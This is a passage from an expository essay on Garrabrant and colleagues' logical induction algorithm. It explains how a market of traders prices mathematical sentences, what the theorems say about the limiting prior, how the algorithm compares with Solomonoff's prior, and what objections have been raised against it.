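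For a simple case, suppose that only two traders bet on a sentence whose price is p. One has weight 1/4 and buys 0.9 − p shares, and the other has weight 1/8 and buys 0.3 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. Their trades cancel out when

(1/4)(0.9 − p) + (1/8)(0.3 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.7. This is the average of 0.9 and 0.3 with weights in the ratio 2:1.

Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − a shares of A, where a is the price of A, and another buys 0.5 − b shares of B, where b is the price of B. On their own they would set the prices at 0.8 and 0.5. If a third trader of equal weight exploits the implication from A to B as described above, the trades cancel at a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, so the difference in price falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The third trader gains at least 0.01 a day at the expense of the other two, whose budgets limit how long this can continue. If it uses its gains to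 trade ten times as many shares for a given difference in price, the difference falls to about 0.014.

The proof that the criterion holds is short. The combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 over all days. After weighting, the possible losses of all the copies add up to 2. The weighted gain of a single copy is therefore at most 3, so a copy of trader k with budget b can gain at most

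3 · 2^(k+b).

If trader k exploited the market, its losses would be bounded, so a copy with a large enough budget would make the same trades from day k on and gain without limit, which is impossible.

Continuity also lets the market price sentences that refer to their own prices. We can use Gödel's methods to write, for each day n, a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.5. If traders bought at every price below 0.5 and sold at every other price, the market could not settle on a price. It can settle when trading strategies are continuous, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price then tends to 0.5 as n grows. The price eventually gets so close to 0.5 that no trader can profit from guessing whether it is above or below.

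### Learning before the proofs arrive

The theorems about finite stages mostly concern the probability of the nth sentence in a list on day n. Suppose that a program lists sentences that are all theorems. It has to write each sentence down quickly, but the proofs can be arbitrarily long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor gives to the nth sentence on day n tends to 1. For example, suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA can't prove this for all inputs at once, but it can prove it for each particular input by running the program. For all large enough n, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if the program takes millions of years to finish.

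Matching sentence n to day n is a convention. If a list adds two sentences a day, its even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences form two lists that a fast program can also write, and the theorem applies to each. Similar arguments cover faster rates.

The result extends to relationships between sentences. If a fast program lists groups of seven sentences and PA proves that exactly three in each group are true, the seven prices for group n on day n add up to nearly 3 for large n, even if the prices don't show which three are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for all linear inequalities between truth values that a fast program can list, provided the coefficients are bounded. Logical inductors are therefore inductively coherent.

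When the truth values look random, the inductor learns their frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of sentences *pseudorandom* with frequency p if every sentence on it is provable or refutable and the fraction of true sentences tends to p in every infinite part of the list that a fast program could pick out, including parts whose selection depends continuously on the market's prices. The price of the nth sentence on day n then also tends to p. If it were below p by some fixed margin infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days, limit its unsettled purchases to one share in total, and gain on average.

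A logical inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to "the digit of pi at position f(n) is a 7" for large n, where f grows too fast for anyone to compute these digits in time. As in the Benford test, this relies on an unproved assumption, here that the digits are pseudorandom.

The frequency of true sentences need not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a particular distant digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. If the cluster of 1,000 is true, then at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next cluster is false, then at least 90% of the first 11,111 are false. A reasoner who assigns 50% to every sentence will seem badly calibrated at both points, although nobody without access to the digits could do better. A more general version of the theorem uses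 only selections sparse enough that the reasoner can find out whether one selected sentence is true before the next is selected. It implies that a logical inductor's prices for these sentences tend to 0.5 if the digits are unpredictable.

Some of the other results would be unimpressive on their own. For any computable function f, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 on day n, for large n, to PA having no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. A program that assumes every set of axioms is consistent until it finds a contradiction would do the same. But given a list of inconsistent sets of axioms, that program would assume each one is consistent until it found the contradiction. If a fast program generates the list, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 on day n, for large n, to the nth set being inconsistent, even if the shortest contradiction is much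 too long to find by then.

### The limit as a prior

The price of every sentence converges. If a sentence's price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could gain at least 0.20 each time by buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one. The price converges whatever order a program lists the theorems in, so the program can't keep the probabilities swinging forever. Demski showed that a program can do this to some Bayesian reasoners.

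The limiting prices, P∞, form a coherent assignment for PA, because a trader could exploit any lasting violation of the probability axioms just as it could exploit a mispriced implication.

P∞ also gives a positive probability to every sentence that PA doesn't refute. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader with 1 to spend could buy one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another when it is below 1/8, and so on. It would never spend more than 1, but its number of shares would grow without limit. Since PA doesn't refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth 1, so the trader would exploit the market. The argument depends on valuing shares by plausible worlds, because the trader may never collect anything.

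Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any list of sentences that a program can write and that is consistent with PA, P∞ gives the first n sentences at least some fixed positive probability of all being true, however large n is. This matters for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as set theory, because each axiom could have positive probability while the probability of their all being true was zero. That would happen if P∞ treated the axioms as independent coin tosses.

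The lower limit for an individual sentence depends on its description length. Let κ(A) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints A. There is a positive constant C such that, for every sentence A that PA doesn't refute,

P∞(A) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(A)).

If PA doesn't prove A, then P∞(A) is also at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(A)). The theorem covers every logical inductor, and the criterion doesn't involve weights, so the penalty for length does not come from the weights in the algorithm. The penalty limits how low the probability can fall but does not force long sentences to be improbable.

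To compare P∞ with Solomonoff's prior, add new symbols to the language for the bits of an unknown sequence. For some positive constant C and every finite sequence x,

P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x),

so P∞ *dominates* M. Solomonoff's error bound therefore applies to P∞ with log2(1/C) added to the description length of the source. M doesn't dominate P∞ in return, for the same reason that it doesn't dominate the modified Demski prior.

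P∞ is a logical prior, and it is *approximable* because a program can compute each day's prices in turn. It isn't *computable*, since no coherent assignment for PA is. By the theorem of Sawin and Demski, it also can't give probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. In particular, if PA is consistent, P∞ gives the consistency of PA a probability below 1, even though the inductor's probability that no contradiction will appear within any particular computable limit approaches 1.

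We also can't calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and calculate a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for its proof while also looking, with smaller and smaller margins, for a day after the calculated one on which the price is outside the margin. If the sentence is a theorem, we will find the proof and never find such a day. If it isn't, the limiting price is below 1, so we will eventually find such a day. But no procedure can decide which sentences PA proves.

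### Traders in place of programs

The two methods compare as follows:

| | Solomonoff's prior | Logical induction algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What it combines | Programs that print a whole sequence | Traders that bet on whichever sentences they choose |
| Weights | 2 to the minus program length | 2 to the minus the trader's place in the list plus its budget |
| Effect of new information | Bayes' rule removes programs that made a mistake | Traders gain or lose, and the prices adjust |
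| Computability | Approximable | Computable each day, approximable in the limit |
| Guarantee | A bound on the total squared error | A limit on each trader's gains, but no useful rate of convergence |

The most important difference is that a trader can specialise. The earlier mixture of two sources never learns that the even bits are 0, because Bayes' rule scores each source on all its predictions together. A trader could ignore the odd bits and buy shares in "this even bit is 0" at the mixture's price of 0.75. It would gain 0.25 each time, so prices that no trader can exploit must come to reflect the pattern. Another trader might earn money on the odd bits and keep using it to push down the price of a 0 on the even bits. This would only increase the specialist's gains, which must stay limited if no trader can exploit the prices.

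A specialised trader can also exploit relationships between sentences. If PA proves two sentences equivalent, the trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one before either is settled. As with the implications, the two prices must converge along a list of such pairs. The known theorems about M cover only its prediction of the later of two related bits, given all the bits before it.

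This flexibility comes with a much weaker guarantee about mistakes. Solomonoff's bound for a source with a 10-bit description is about 3.5. A trader with a 10-bit program might be 1,000th on the list, and with a budget of 1, the limit on its gains would then be 3 · 2^1001. This is partly due to the choice of weights, since replacing 2^(−k) with 1/(k(k + 1)) would reduce the limit to about 6 million and keep the proof intact.

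Better weights can't remove the delay before a bet pays out. Suppose the proof of sentence n arrives on day 2^n, and a trader can afford only one bet at a time. It bets on sentence 1 and gets the result on day 2, then bets on sentences 2, 4 and 16 in turn, getting the results on days 4, 16 and 65,536. By then it has completed four bets, while the market may have mispriced thousands of other sentences without losing money on them. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because each bit is revealed before the next prediction.

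### Objections

The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. To check a list of prices for 100 sentences, it must consider about 10^30 combinations of truth values, and it may have to check a vast number of lists. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use and should be compared with Solomonoff's theory. They point out that its idea of weighting a collection of experts later became common in statistics and machine learning. They also note that stricter time limits on the traders would give a faster inductor that learns fewer patterns. Their defense is fair as long as nobody presents the algorithm as a way to estimate actual probabilities.

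A more serious problem is that the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days to anything we like, so every price on day 23 could be 0. They had criticised coherence in the limit for allowing a reasoner to be certain of two incompatible claims until a program finishes running. Their criterion prevents a reasoner from doing this indefinitely over a list of such claims, but still allows it for any single pair. The criterion alone therefore gives no guarantee to someone with a finite amount of time.

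The same limitation applies to famous conjectures. In the discussion under Yuan's article, David Corfield objected that the algorithm can't concentrate on a chosen claim. He considered a mathematician's reasons for believing a particular conjecture, such as analogies between areas of mathematics, to be among the most interesting parts of the subject. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that if two lists of hard sentences usually agree in truth value and a fast program can write both, a logical inductor will learn to use one as evidence about the other. More generally, if mathematicians' creative leaps follow a procedure that a polynomial-time program could carry out, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate.

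This shows that the inductor can learn from analogies, but Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use fit into two matching lists. The argument also needs the procedure to succeed repeatedly, and the Riemann hypothesis gives a trader only one bet, which isn't enough to exploit a market. The theorems also don't determine how much Zhang's result on prime gaps should raise our confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the question Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with.

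It is also hard to explain why a logical inductor changes its probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, acknowledge that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". When a new theorem is proved, some worlds stop being plausible, the budgets change, and the algorithm searches for new prices. No step assesses how strongly the theorem supports a particular sentence.

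There are two partial replies. The first is that conditional probabilities still make sense. Dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B on each day gives a logical inductor for PA with B as an extra axiom. Early prices can be so incoherent that this ratio is far above 1, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. The second reply is that the price of the nth sentence on day n comes close to the inductor's expected value for its price on a later day. Bayesian reasoners have the same property, and it rules out changes that the inductor could have predicted. But neither reply explains the size of an individual change.

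The probabilities also depend on arbitrary choices, as Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal computer. Different lists of traders can lead to different prices, and so can different fixed points, since the adjustment may leave more than one list of prices unchanged. These choices make no difference to theorems in the limit, because every logical inductor gives them probability 1. But for undecidable sentences, the criterion only keeps the limiting probability away from 0 and 1, and it doesn't require two inductors to agree on the consistency of PA. This is a reason not to treat P∞(A) as the one correct probability of an undecidable sentence, but the theorems about learning still hold for every logical inductor.

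The market might be unnecessary if M learned every computable regularity without it, as M was supposed to. Nobody has proved that M does so, which is why cousin_it retracted the proposal to condition M on theorems. M may perform better than anyone has proved, but the known results about it don't cover the relationships between unproved sentences that a logical inductor learns.

### A top-down definition of a limited reasoner

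Logical induction takes a top-down approach. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They design their algorithm for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation by fast traders, and prove that ten others follow, more than any earlier proposal derived from one condition. The algorithm lacks three: efficiency, the ability to choose which questions to work on, and certainty about general laws after checking all their cases. The remaining two are open questions.

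But the condition describes a time-limited reasoner facing time-limited opponents, which is where the bottom-up approach starts. The 10% probability for a distant digit of pi comes from the daily prices. P∞ gives each possible value of that digit a probability of 0 or 1, as does any other coherent prior for PA. So convergence to P∞ is not what makes the earlier probabilities reasonable. Someone who knew only that a computation converges to P∞ would have no reason to trust any of its intermediate values.

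The work therefore counts as a success for both approaches, though only a partial one for the bottom-up approach. The limit on each trader's gains is the counterpart of dominance that Fox's proposal lacked, and it applies to a sequence of computable prices rather than an uncomputable prior. But a bottom-up theory should also establish how good the probabilities are after a given amount of computation, and the criterion does not.
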